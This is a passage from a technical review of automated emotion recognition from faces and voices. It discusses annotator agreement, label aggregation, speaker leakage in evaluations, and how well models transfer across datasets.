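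The field could overlook this question for a long time because labels are convenient. *Labels and Emotions Machine Learning's Scientific Objects* argues that Ekman's kind of psychology, with its photographs and short list of emotion words, happened to suit machine learning very well. A classifier needs pictures labelled with words, and once thousands of these exist, what the words refer to has no effect on the score.

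### Claiming only to measure what people perceive

Some developers now make a weaker claim, that their software measures expression or perceived emotion, not feelings. The two versions of this claim support different conclusions.

The more modest version of the claim covers only movement, such as lowered brows or a louder voice. Barrett, in an essay for Scientific American, argued that this is all emotion software detects. That is true of programs that list action units, though even they make mistakes. In a 2017 contest, developers trained 38 such programs on a million images, and none reached 83% accuracy against expert coders on everyday photographs. A network trained on emotion labels does more, because it predicts which emotion word people would choose for a movement, and that depends on how people interpret the movement as well as on the movement itself.

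There is fairly good evidence that models can estimate the emotion observers perceive. WavLM's arousal estimates on MuSE agreed with observers' ratings at a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of .48, although it had trained only on podcasts. This is enough for some uses. A company can check whether a synthetic voice will sound irritated to customers, and a film archive can search for scenes that viewers would call frightening. A call centre can reasonably send a caller who sounds furious to an experienced member of staff, since a human operator would react to the same sound.

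A claim about perceived emotion still needs two details that product descriptions tend to leave out: whose perception it refers to and what the raters knew. The raters may come from one country and often disagree among themselves. Participants in Le Mau and colleagues' study changed their judgement of a face when they learned what was happening in the scene. A score for "perceived anger" from a cropped image therefore predicts the opinion of a stranger who has seen only the crop, and people who work with the person pictured may perceive something else.

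The weaker claim does not cover uses that depend on the person's actual state. People who act on software that flags a driver as distressed or a patient as low want to know how that person feels, and treating perceived emotion as felt emotion can harm the driver or patient. Yet Wong and colleagues found that health care was among the most common purposes of speech emotion papers, and El-Tawil and colleagues note that mental health work needs models of what patients themselves report.

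A developer in that position can test the software against the outcome that matters, without using emotion labels. Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh who reviewed Cowen's paper for *Nature*, told Scientific American that there is no one-to-one mapping between expression and emotion, and that nobody can pick out depressed people on the street. But he thought that facial measurements in a clinical interview could estimate how severe a person's depression is. Researchers can check such an estimate against a clinician's diagnosis, which is also uncertain but does not depend on a stranger's judgement of the patient's face.

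## How far do human annotators agree, and what does disagreement do to a model?

Software that predicts perceived emotion has a clear target only if observers perceive roughly the same thing, and often they don't. Mollahosseini and colleagues had two trained annotators independently label each of 36,000 AffectNet photographs, and the two chose the same category for only 60.7%. Listeners agree even less about the emotion in podcast speech.

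### How a recording gets its label

To build AffectNet, the team first searched the web with about 362 English queries, such as "joyful girl" and "furious young lady", that combined emotion words with words for gender, age or ethnicity. Native speakers of five other languages wrote their own versions, because direct translations returned the wrong faces.

The search term used to find an image would have been a poor label for it. Annotators labelled 12% of the results of searches for angry faces as angry and 30% as happy, and only 4% of the results of searches for fear as fearful. People mostly publish cheerful pictures, so someone had to check each face. The annotators trained on sets of 200 images and discussed their answers with the researchers. They then gave each image one of eight labels (seven emotions and neutral) or marked it "none", "uncertain" or "no face".

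*EMO-SUPERB* (2024) counts 14,363 online workers who annotated MSP-Podcast. For each clip, a worker picks one main emotion from eight or "other", and can then tick several more from a list of 17. A clip gets 6.7 annotations on average, according to *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*. The quality control, described in Chou's *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2024), excludes workers who keep disagreeing with the others and pauses the job when agreement drops too low. This catches careless workers, but it may also remove people who hear emotion differently.

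What the raters see and hear also matters. For CREMA-D, a corpus of 91 actors, people judged the voice alone, the face alone, or both. Chou points out that many speech studies used the labels from people who had also seen the face. A network trained on those labels has to predict from sound judgements that were based partly on sight.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who label clips at random will still agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two raters, corrects for this:

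$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of clips on which the raters agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 60 of 100 clips, and each rater uses neutral 50 times, happy 30 times and angry 20 times. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would choose neutral on .5 × .5 = .25 of the clips, happy on .3 × .3 = .09 and angry on .2 × .2 = .04. Chance agreement is therefore .38, and kappa is (.60 − .38)/(1 − .38), or about .35. On AffectNet, if both annotators used each category about as often as it occurs in the whole collection, chance agreement is about 19% and kappa about .5.

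Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports values of .48 for IEMOCAP and .23 for MSP-Podcast. Lower agreement on MSP-Podcast is expected, because IEMOCAP's actors try to make an emotion obvious, while podcast speakers usually have no reason to.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer dominates. If two raters each call 90 of 100 clips neutral and agree on 84, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is .11. *UrduSpeech* (2026) reports a real example, in ratings of sound quality rather than emotion. About 88% of the scores were within a point of each other, but Fleiss' kappa was .14 because nearly every score was a 4 or a 5. This effect probably explains little of the low figure for MSP-Podcast, whose clips were deliberately chosen to be emotional.

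Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible, because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D_o* is the average disagreement between ratings of the same clip, and *D_e* is the average disagreement expected if the ratings were assigned to clips at random. The researcher decides how much each kind of disagreement counts. On a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 might count much less than a 1 against a 5. If every mismatch counts the same, the example with three emotions has a *D_o* of .40 and a *D_e* of .62, so alpha is about .36, nearly the same as kappa.

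Krippendorff's alpha for the ratings in MSP-Podcast is .33 for valence, .27 for arousal and .21 for dominance. Krippendorff advised relying on data only when alpha is above .8, drawing tentative conclusions between .67 and .8, and discarding anything lower. All three values fall in the range he would discard, but they describe single listeners, and networks train on averages, which are more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of an average of 6.7 such listeners at roughly .77 for valence and .71 for arousal. This is why a network can reach a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of .7 against the averages even though individual listeners agree poorly.

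### Thirty faces and 198 raters

Cabitza, Campagner and Mattioli (2022), in *The unbearable (technical) unreliability of automated facial emotion recognition*, looked for agreement figures in the papers describing widely used face datasets. They found figures for only six of the datasets, about a third. None reached .8, and the two highest, .78 and .76, were for posed faces. The figure for EMOTIC, a set of web photographs with 26 emotion labels, was .30. Mattioli and Cabitza (2024), in *Not in My Face*, a review of 96 articles, still listed missing agreement figures among the field's problems.

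Cabitza and colleagues then ran their own test with 30 stills from a short video, in which a professor wakes a student who has fallen asleep in an online class and everybody laughs. They asked 198 students in Milan to score each face for seven emotions, from 1 (absent) to 5 (very intense). About half the students watched the silent video first.

When the researchers compared only the emotions each student had scored highest, alpha was .32 without the video and .34 with it. Among students who had seen the video, alpha for single emotions ranged from .37 for surprise to .66 for anger. No value reached .67. The video improved six of the nine agreement measures by between .02 and .08, so context helped a little.

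Another 51 students, who also watched the video, saw five of the pictures twice in the questionnaire. Each student's two answers agreed at .41 on the highest-scored emotions, only slightly better than different students had agreed with one another. For single emotions, agreement was .56 to .76. People therefore disagree partly because they are unsure and would answer differently on another occasion.

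Cabitza and colleagues conclude that one cannot speak of accuracy for this technology. Their experiment is too small to prove that, with only five people in one light-hearted scene. The scene showed hardly any fear or disgust, and alpha, like kappa, falls when most ratings are the same. The video also came from a stock-footage site, so the students in it may be actors, although the researchers call the expressions genuine. The low agreement figures from the datasets are stronger evidence.

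### What voting throws away

Researchers usually settle disagreements by a vote, in which an emotion needs either more than half of the votes (the majority rule) or more votes than any other emotion (the plurality rule). Zhang and colleagues give the example of five listeners, of whom one hears neutral speech, two hear anger and two hear sadness, so no emotion wins under either rule. Corpora label such clips "no agreement", "mixed" or "X", and most researchers drop them.

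Chou calculated how much each rule discards:

| Corpus | Clips lost, majority rule | Ratings lost, majority rule | Clips lost, plurality rule | Ratings lost, plurality rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 35.8% | 53.0% | 8.6% | 40.6% |
| IEMOCAP | 31.4% | 49.4% | 25.3% | 45.7% |
| MSP-Podcast | 44.8% | 59.9% | 19.9% | 49.2% |

The share of lost ratings is so high because a hard label also drops the minority votes on the clips that stay.

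Most researchers apply the same rule to their test clips, which makes the test easier than real speech. Call-centre software has to give an answer for every caller, including those on whom five listeners would split 2-2-1. The effect may be large, since Pandey and colleagues' model did far worse on film clips that divided viewers, and the benchmark had already excluded the most divisive ones.

Some teams try to recover the discarded clips. *Sentipolis* (2026) combines "other" and "no agreement" into a new label, "vague". One entry to a 2024 contest, *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024), calculated how often each rater had matched the consensus, removed the raters below a threshold, and counted the votes again. More clips then get a winning label, but only because the raters who most often disagreed have been removed. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) instead discards any podcast clip with a vote outside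 the eight standard emotions.

### Does agreement cap accuracy?

Cabitza and colleagues hold that no model can outperform its human reference. They estimate a system's real accuracy by multiplying its measured accuracy by the share of labels that are correct, so a system that scores 95% on labels that are 96% correct would really be right about 91% of the time. This reasoning applies only when a correct answer exists apart from the labels, such as the emotion a person felt. If the aim is to predict what observers perceive, the observers' answers are the target, and accuracy is limited by how predictable those answers are.

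That limit is higher than the rate at which two people agree. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain face happy and 40% would call it neutral. Two people picked at random agree .6² + .4² = 52% of the time, but a program that always answers "happy" matches a random person 60% of the time. This holds for any split of opinion, because

$$\sum_k p_k^2 \le \max_k p_k$$

where *p* is the share of people who choose emotion *k*. The left side is the agreement rate, and the right side is the best score any program can expect on that face against one annotator's label.

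The highest accuracy a model can reach rises with the number of people who label each face. For the same face, "happy" wins a vote of five people 68% of the time and a vote of 41 people about 90% of the time. Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation for Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, trained and tested the same kind of network on three sets of photographs. It scored 66.2% on AffectNet, which mostly has one rater per face, 85.2% on FERPlus, which has ten, and 92.9% on RAF-DB, which has about forty. The sets differ in other ways too, so the number of raters probably explains only part of the gap.

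The network's score of 66.2% can't be compared directly with the human agreement of 60.7%, because the network had seven options and the annotators had eleven, including "none", on which they agreed only 10% of the time. The detailed figures from Mollahosseini and colleagues allow a fairer comparison. Averaged over the same seven emotions, a second annotator repeated the first one's label for 65% of faces. The average rises to 73% if we count only faces for which the second annotator also chose one of the seven. The best networks, which score 66% to 68%, are therefore about as good as another trained annotator or slightly worse.

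When the two annotators of AffectNet's own test set disagreed about an image, the team favoured the label that matched the search query, and otherwise picked one of the two at random. Random picks therefore decided the labels of about 28% of the test images, and no system can learn to predict those picks.

A network can also do better than a new observer by learning the habits of particular labellers. Chou trained separate networks on the labels of individual IEMOCAP raters. One rater had given nearly half of their labels to happiness and 8% to neutral, and the network trained on them found 77% of the happy test clips but 8% of the neutral ones. Another had answered neutral 70% of the time, and that network found 87% of the neutral clips and 11% of the happy ones. The second rater had labelled only 422 clips, possibly unusual ones, but the networks clearly learned their raters' habits. Copying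 such habits, which may include prejudices about certain groups, raises the test score if the same people labelled the test clips, but it doesn't help users who deal with different observers.

### Training on the votes, or on each voter

If voting discards information, the obvious remedy is to train on soft labels, which keep the distribution of votes. Chou tested this on IEMOCAP with four emotions, using a formula that leaves every emotion a small share:

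$$p_k = \frac{n_k + 0.75}{N + 4 \times 0.75}$$

If two of three raters hear happiness and one hears neutral speech, the soft label is .46 for happiness, .29 for neutral and .125 each for anger and sadness. Soft labels also raised the number of usable clips from 5,531 to 7,774. Chou then trained a network for each of five raters and joined the networks in various combinations. All the test clips had a majority label.

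| Training labels | Unweighted average recall (UAR) | Recall, happy | Recall, neutral | Recall, sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | .575 | .450 | .557 | .658 |
| Soft labels | .571 | .629 | .497 | .531 |
| Hard and soft networks joined | .586 | .536 | .597 | .617 |
| Best single rater | .597 | .643 | .388 | .626 |
| Five single-rater networks joined | .602 | .615 | .496 | .662 |
| All seven networks joined | .615 | .603 | .546 | .666 |

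Soft labels alone greatly improved the recognition of happiness but worsened that of sadness and neutral speech, with no overall gain. Joining all seven networks gained 4 points over hard labels, but joining networks usually raises scores even when they all train on the same labels, and Chou's comparison doesn't control for this. One rater's labels worked better than the group's consensus, most likely because that rater had labelled 7,845 clips, far more than the 5,531 left after the vote.

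In further experiments on four English corpora, Chou kept every clip and every vote for both training and testing. Networks trained this way did better under various test conditions than those trained on clips with a majority or plurality winner. Chou also changed the training loss, because people often hear sadness and neutral speech in the same clip but seldom sadness and happiness. The loss rises when the network predicts a combination that raters rarely chose, and this improved scores on MSP-Podcast even when the test allowed only one emotion per clip. Others now use soft targets too. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance* (2025) describes a system trained on the full distribution of listeners' choices in MSP-Podcast.

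Researchers can now predict individual listeners' ratings on a much larger scale. Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025), in *More Similar than Dissimilar*, trained one network on MSP-Podcast with a separate output for each of 1,998 annotators who had rated at least 30 clips. On held-out podcast clips, this network predicted the average ratings better than a network trained directly on averages. It also predicted individual annotators' arousal ratings better, but not their valence ratings.

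The network can also adapt to a new person without further training. Given a few dozen clips that the person has rated, the program finds which of the 1,998 known annotators' outputs best matches those ratings, and uses that output from then on. On three other corpora, this worked better than the alternatives that also skipped training, such as picking a known annotator at random, and using a small set of the person's ratings worked nearly as well as using all of them. But people don't always agree with themselves, as the repeated pictures in Milan showed, which limits how well any network can predict one person's ratings.

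### Several emotions at once

Sometimes observers disagree because the person shows two emotions. Lachmann, Israelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not all Blends are Equal*, recorded 58 actors to create BLEMORE, a set of 3,050 video clips of single and blended emotions. The actors used their faces, bodies and wordless sounds such as laughs and groans. They performed every pairing of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness, either in equal parts or with one emotion stronger. The researchers label the unequal blends 70/30, but they did not ask the actors for exact proportions.

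Presence accuracy counts a clip as correct only if the system identifies exactly the right emotion or pair of emotions. Salience accuracy, which applies only to blends, also requires the system to identify the stronger emotion or label the two as equal. On clips of 15 actors who were not in the training data, the best baseline for presence accuracy reached .33 with 16 possible answers, and a different baseline reached .18 for salience accuracy with 30 possible answers.

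People also find blended emotions hard to recognise. In an earlier experiment with 18 of the actors, viewers who had both sound and picture correctly named both emotions in a blend 43% of the time. The labels are the emotions the actors were told to portray, so some errors may be due to the acting.

The BLEMORE challenge invited other teams to do better. Chapariniya, Farhadipour and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model Embeddings Meet Blended Emotions*, combined twelve networks for the face, the body and the voice, and came sixth with .39 for presence and .17 for salience. They trained several of the networks on soft labels that encode the blend, so a 70/30 mix of anger and fear becomes .7 for anger and .3 for fear. Their loss was the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

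$$D = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

which differs from the cross-entropy loss only by an amount that depends on the label and not on the network. Training therefore pushes the network in the same direction under either loss, and the benefit comes from the soft labels.

The challenge still requires a discrete answer, so a program has to convert the probabilities to 50/50 if the two highest are close enough and to 70/30 otherwise. Chapariniya and colleagues searched for the best threshold for "close enough" on five groups of actors and got values from .05 to .43. At the lowest threshold the program labels almost every blend unequal, while at the highest it labels most of them equal. The researchers attribute this variation to actors blending emotions in their own ways. Their combined score, the average of presence and salience, fell from .311 on the actors used for tuning to .279 on new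 ones.

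## Do the scores hold for new speakers, new faces and new datasets?

A company that installs emotion recognition software will use it on people who were not in the training data. Many published scores come from an easier test, in which the same actors appear in both the training and test clips. Even a system that works on new people from one dataset can fail on recordings that another team made.

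### New people in the same corpus

The speech part of RAVDESS has 1,440 clips by 24 actors. The easiest way to make a test set is to take a fifth of the clips at random, but then every actor is almost certain to appear in both the training and test sets. The network can learn how each actor sounds when angry and use this on the test clips, a problem researchers call speaker leakage. Every actor performs every emotion, so knowing who is speaking does not reveal the emotion, but it makes the task much easier.

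Augmentation can cause a worse leak. Developers often enlarge a small corpus with altered copies of each clip, for example with added noise, a higher pitch or a slower tempo. If they make the copies before splitting the corpus, versions of one recording end up in both the training and test sets, and the network can get the answer right by recognising the recording. Normalisation can also leak test data. Some developers subtract each speaker's average from the measurements so that a naturally loud voice doesn't look angry, and they use the test clips to calculate that average. A real system would need several recordings of a new person before it could do this.

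In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) measured how much these habits inflate scores. They trained each of seven network configurations from five published papers under two conditions, with the same settings. In the first, they split the clips at random, after adding the altered copies if the original paper had done so. In the second, they kept the test speakers out of training and altered only training clips. They used RAVDESS, EmoDB and SAVEE (an English corpus with four speakers). Accuracy was lower in the second condition for all 21 combinations of configuration and dataset, by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. The table shows one configuration from each paper, with accuracy on shared speakers before the arrow and on new speakers after it.

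| Network | RAVDESS, 8 emotions | EmoDB, 7 emotions | SAVEE, 7 emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 with a small classifier | 84.7 → 70.8 | 96.8 → 89.9 | 84.4 → 58.8 |
| Convolutional network with a transformer | 91.5 → 55.2 | 93.4 → 64.2 | 89.1 → 29.6 |
| Convolutional network | 84.7 → 36.9 | 92.5 → 54.9 | 88.1 → 25.0 |
| Recurrent network with attention | 74.2 → 52.1 | 79.0 → 60.0 | 64.4 → 33.0 |
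| Vision transformer on spectrograms | 52.4 → 38.5 | 61.7 → 53.4 | 54.9 → 33.1 |

The largest drop was on SAVEE, from 88.1% to 25.0%. Leakage may not account for all of it, because the network trained on only two speakers when one of the four was kept for testing and another for validation, but on all four in the random split.

The altered copies seem to matter a great deal. Configurations that used them lost between 29 and 63 points, and the others lost between 7 and 31. The researchers also tested one of these networks on EARS, a corpus of 749 clips, one for each of 107 speakers in each of seven emotions. In the random split, the training data could not include another recording of a test speaker expressing the same emotion, only altered copies of the test clip itself. The network's drop from 80.4% to 49.6% therefore probably comes mostly from the copies.

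Baah-Mensah and Owusu's experiment doesn't separate the effect of familiar voices from the effects of copied clips and fewer training voices, so their conclusion that most of the published performance on acted corpora comes from recognising speakers is too strong. Random-split scores are still clearly a poor guide to how a system will do with new people.

The frozen wav2vec 2.0 network kept the largest share of its accuracy on new speakers: 84% on RAVDESS, 93% on EmoDB and 70% on SAVEE. It had been pre-trained on 960 hours of unlabelled speech, and the developers trained only a small classifier on top. Baah-Mensah and Owusu, who tested only one such configuration, suggest that pre-training may have removed individual voice traits. A simpler explanation is that a small classifier on fixed features has less capacity to memorise. The vision transformer lost slightly fewer points on average,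 but its accuracy was lower to begin with.

The loss also depends on which emotions the network has to separate. When the recurrent network had to separate only anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech on EmoDB, it lost 7 points instead of 19. With all seven emotions, the same network's accuracy varied widely between new EmoDB speakers, with a standard deviation of 13 points, so it may work well for one caller and badly for another.

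Many corpora have too few speakers for a reliable test of this kind. Zhang and colleagues list the number of speakers for 32 corpora, and 12 of these have fewer than ten. They used random splits instead for corpora with fewer than four speakers.

The leak is more direct in speech-based depression detection, because a speaker usually has the same label in every clip. A network can therefore predict the label by recognising a speaker from its training data. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) reports much lower accuracy on unseen speakers. When the network's features held almost no information about speaker identity, its accuracy was between 62% and 67%.

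Facial video systems need the same precaution. In *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition*, Eing, Luna-Jiménez and colleagues (2026) kept each actor's clips in a single fold. They trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen network that had been pre-trained on about two million general videos. Unweighted average recall (UAR) was 76.4% on RAVDESS and 79.4% on CREMA-D, so fixed pre-trained features again did reasonably well on new people.

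### What changes from one dataset to the next

A new dataset brings new people, and usually several other changes too:

- **Recording:** microphones, rooms, cameras and lighting differ. FERPlus images are 48 by 48 grey pixels, while AffectNet's faces come from ordinary web photographs.
- **Acted or naturalistic speech:** a network trained on performances may have to deal with everyday talk.
- **Label set:** RAVDESS includes "calm" and "surprise", which CREMA-D lacks. When Eing and colleagues tested networks across the two, they simply left "surprise" out.
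- **Label source:** one dataset may have expressed labels and the other perceived ones.
- **Language:** both the words and the typical melody of speech change.
- **Population:** about 77% of the people in RAF-DB are white, whereas AffectNet's makers searched the web in six languages.

Since these changes tend to come together, a drop in score rarely has one identifiable cause.

Researchers can at least measure how far apart two datasets are. Turnbull and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. They first ran the photographs through a network trained on ordinary images, which turned each one into a list of numbers. A function *k*, called a kernel, then scores how similar two lists are. It gives 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as they move apart. For two datasets *X* and *Y*,

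$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where 𝔼 means the average over pairs. The first two terms are the average similarity within each dataset, and the last is the average similarity between them. Suppose those averages are .80 within the first dataset, .70 within the second and .74 across the two. Then MMD² is .80 + .70 − 1.48 = .02, and the MMD is .14. If photographs from different datasets resembled each other as much as photographs from the same one, the result would be zero.

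Turnbull and colleagues converted the distance into a similarity score, e raised to the power −MMD, so that 1 means identical. RAF-DB and FERPlus were the closest pair at .938, followed by AffectNet and RAF-DB at .915 and AffectNet and FERPlus at .901. These scores are based only on how the pictures look, not on how people labelled them.

### Faces: a worse model or a noisier test?

Turnbull and colleagues trained the same large network on each of the three datasets. They cut AffectNet to about 37,000 images to match the others in size and used seven emotions throughout. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

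| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on FERPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 66.2 | 72.2 | 58.8 |
| RAF-DB | 49.5 | 92.9 | 74.5 |
| FERPlus | 41.8 | 81.0 | 85.2 |

The network trained on RAF-DB scores 92.9% on RAF-DB's own test but 49.5% on AffectNet. A network trained on AffectNet itself scores only 66.2% there, because the labels are so noisy that two trained annotators chose the same one for only 61% of faces. About 27 of the 43 points lost therefore come from the harder test, and about 17 from training on a different dataset. The network trained on FERPlus drops from 85.2% to 41.8%, with about 19 points due to the harder test and about 24 to training on a different dataset.

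The network trained on AffectNet scores higher on RAF-DB (72.2%) than on AffectNet itself, but still 21 points below a network trained on RAF-DB. A fair measure of the loss from moving to a new dataset is therefore the gap to a network trained on that dataset, which averages 18 points over the six transfers in the table.

Measured this way, the losses are also larger between datasets with lower similarity scores. They are 11 and 12 points between RAF-DB and FERPlus, 17 and 21 between AffectNet and RAF-DB, and 24 and 26 between AffectNet and FERPlus. Three pairs of datasets are too few to establish a rule, but visual distance seems to predict the loss. Some of the loss may also come from differences in labelling, since a network trained on the target dataset learns how its annotators distinguish sadness from neutral, for example.

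A network trained on the dataset used for testing does not always score best, though. *SpEmoC* (2026) reports that a multimodal network trained on MELD, a collection of television scenes, had a weighted F1 of 58.9 on MELD and 32.6 on another video collection, CAER. Weighted F1 gives common emotions more weight. A version trained on CAER reached only 36.0 on CAER and never correctly identified fear, disgust or sadness. On macro-F1, which counts every emotion equally, the version trained on MELD scored 17.6 on CAER and the one trained on CAER scored 12.7. Training on a very uneven mix of emotions can evidently hurt performance more than a change of dataset.

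The kind of label may also affect transfer. *Enhancing Ambiguous Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition with Soft Label-based Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that networks trained on the film clips in DFEW with soft labels were more accurate on a relabelled version of FERV39k than networks trained only on hard labels.

### Voices: from near guessing to 91%

The worst results for speech come from *SER Evals* (Osman, Kaplan and Nadeem, 2024), which gathered 19 corpora in 13 languages, mapped their labels to a common set, and trained a small classifier on top of each of nine pre-trained networks. After the mapping, nine of the corpora, in six languages, had matching emotions and could be used for cross-corpus tests. The large second version of Whisper did best on the corpora its classifier had trained on, with an average macro-F1 of .78, but averaged .19 on the others. Guessing among six or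 seven emotions would score about .15.

Even the .19 benefited from information that a real system would lack. Osman and colleagues corrected each network's outputs for the difference in emotion frequencies between the training and test corpora. If sadness is rare in the training corpus and common in the test corpus, the correction raises the network's output for sadness. A call centre doesn't know in advance how many of its callers will be sad. The .78 may also be too high, because one of the corpora has only one speaker and so can't provide a test on new speakers.

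Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking*, found much better transfer, at least with one network. They compared eight frozen pre-trained networks on five acted corpora, using five emotions that the corpora share. The clear winner was TRILLsson, a small network that had learned to reproduce the outputs of a larger one built for non-verbal qualities of speech. These are its accuracies in per cent:

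| Trained on | CREMA-D (English) | RAVDESS (English) | EmoDB (German) | AESDD (Greek) | MESD (Mexican Spanish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 79.7 | 72.4 | 79.3 | 67.9 | 51.7 |
| RAVDESS | 62.2 | 96.4 | 80.0 | 58.8 | 54.0 |
| EmoDB | 54.8 | 72.4 | 98.7 | 73.9 | 55.6 |
| AESDD | 53.2 | 69.5 | 91.1 | 93.4 | 53.3 |
| MESD | 49.7 | 48.7 | 58.0 | 63.0 | 88.9 |

Transfer between acted corpora can work even when the language changes. A classifier trained on Greek actors recognised the emotions of German actors 91% of the time. The choice of pre-trained network matters a lot. Averaged over all 20 transfers from one corpus to another, TRILLsson reached 63%, compared with 91% when trained and tested on the same corpus. A small version of Whisper averaged about 41% on the transfers. The MESD corpus is probably hard because its clips are single words and some of its speakers are children.

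The within-corpus scores in this table may be inflated. Phukan and colleagues describe ordinary five-fold cross-validation, and if the same speakers appear in both the training and test data, the true drop on a new corpus is smaller than 28 points. Speaker leakage cannot affect the cross-corpus scores, because each corpus has its own actors.

Scores may fall only modestly on a new corpus if it is in the same language as the training corpus. Talpur, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Corpus Validation of Speech Emotion Recognition in Urdu using Domain-Knowledge Acoustic Features*, used hand-designed features and simple classifiers on three Urdu corpora. Unweighted average recall was up to 13% higher when they tested on the training corpus than when they tested on a different one.

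But scores can be low even when the datasets share a language. *SETEAB* (2026) presents a speech network that had the best average score, 37.5%, in 12 cross-corpus tests between four English datasets (IEMOCAP, MELD, RAVDESS and SAVEE). In *VoiceNet* (2026), the best of ten models that match recordings to text descriptions was 51% accurate on CREMA-D and 32% accurate on IEMOCAP.

Most successful transfers are between corpora built in similar ways. In *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, Halmai and Gosztolya (2026) used the English MSP-Podcast and BIIC-Podcast, a Taiwanese Mandarin corpus with the same annotation protocol. They trained one network on about 100 hours of English and another on about 100 hours of Mandarin, then tested both on Mandarin. On the validation clips, the English network's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) and ordinary correlation were generally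 only .05 to .1 lower than the Mandarin network's for arousal, valence and dominance. Even the Mandarin network predicted valence poorly, with a test-set CCC of .27 against .55 for arousal, which left less room for the English network to score lower on valence.

Networks trained on acted speech tend to do worse on spontaneous speech, even when little else changes. Dong, Jia and Dang (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition*, trained a network on the scripted dialogues in IEMOCAP and tested it on the improvised ones. Both kinds have the same actors, rooms and labelling method, but accuracy was only 51% with four emotions. A network trained on both kinds reached 67% on new speakers. The two tests used different clips, so the 16-point gap is a rough estimate of the loss. Going from spontaneous to acted speech can be harmless. The best podcast-trained network of Triantafyllopoulos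 and colleagues scored higher on EmoDB's actors than on podcasts.

### Pooling datasets and aligning them

The most obvious remedy is to train on several datasets, so that the network cannot rely on the quirks of one. Parry, Palaz and colleagues tried this with six speech datasets in *Analysis of Deep Learning Architectures for Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition* (2019). Recurrent networks tended to overfit the training datasets, while convolutional networks generalised better to a dataset they had not been trained on.

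Researchers have since scaled the idea up. *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* (2026) describes an earlier system, EmoNet, that used one network for 26 corpora, 84,181 recordings in total, and small add-on modules to adapt it.

Li, Glackin and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating HuBERT-based Speech Emotion Recognition Generalisation Capability*, trained HuBERT on five pooled datasets and reached an average F1 of .78 on three test sets. One test set was a held-out fifth of one of the training datasets, so it was not a new source. The best result, .86, was on naturalistic recordings from the team's own dataset, Strong Emotion. If the name is accurate, those emotions are easier to recognise than those in everyday speech.

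For faces, Turnbull and colleagues trained models on each pair of three datasets and tested them on the remaining one. All three pairs scored 3 to 4 points below the better of their two datasets alone, but 5 to 12 points above the worse. For example, a model trained on RAF-DB and AffectNet together scored 70.6% on FERPlus, while one trained on RAF-DB alone scored 74.5%. Pooling is therefore the safer choice for a developer who has no labels from the new setting and so can't tell which dataset is better.

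Another remedy is to make the network's features look the same for both datasets, which is called domain adaptation. The developer needs labelled data from the old setting (the source) and unlabelled data from the new one (the target). In adversarial alignment, an extra classifier tries to guess from the features which dataset a face came from. The main network learns to recognise emotions and, at the same time, to make that guess fail. A component called a gradient reversal layer achieves this by flipping the sign of the classifier's training signal before it reaches the main network:

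$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{emotion}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{domain}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

*θ* stands for the main network's parameters, *η* is the step size, and *λ* sets how strongly training removes signs of the dataset from the features. Each step lowers the error in recognising emotions and raises the error in identifying the dataset. Developers also often add the MMD itself or a term called CORAL to the loss. CORAL makes the features vary together in the same way in both datasets.

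Alignment can cause errors when the source and target data contain different mixes of emotions. If half the source faces are happy and most target faces are neutral, forcing the two sets of features to match can push neutral faces towards "happy".

Ghaedi, BabaAhmadi and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Attention Network with Adversarial Domain Alignment for Robust Cross-Domain Facial Expression Recognition*, compare 17 methods for transferring a ResNet-50 network from RAF-DB to as many as five other face datasets. Average accuracy rose from 51% for a 2016 method to about 70% for the best earlier ones. Their own system averages 74.4%, but its lead depends on a score of 98.0% on FER2013, where no other method exceeds 62%. It doesn't lead on any of the other four datasets, and its average on those is 68.5%, below the 70.2% of a 2024 method. The 36-point gap on FER2013 probably comes from an error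 in that test.

### Adapting during use, without labels

Test-time adaptation adjusts the software while it runs, without the source data, using only the incoming unlabelled recordings. Turnbull and colleagues tested eight such methods on faces, and Dong and colleagues tested eleven on speech.

One family of methods makes the network more certain of its answers. It lowers the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

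where *p* is the network's probability for emotion *k*. With two emotions at .5 each, the entropy is .69, and at .9 and .1 it is .33. A method called TENT changes only a few scaling parameters to bring this number down. On faces it gained at most 3.5 points, when the new dataset had cleaner labels than the old one. On speech, Dong and colleagues found that it did nothing useful. They argue that it assumes a single right answer for each clip, while listeners often disagree about emotions.

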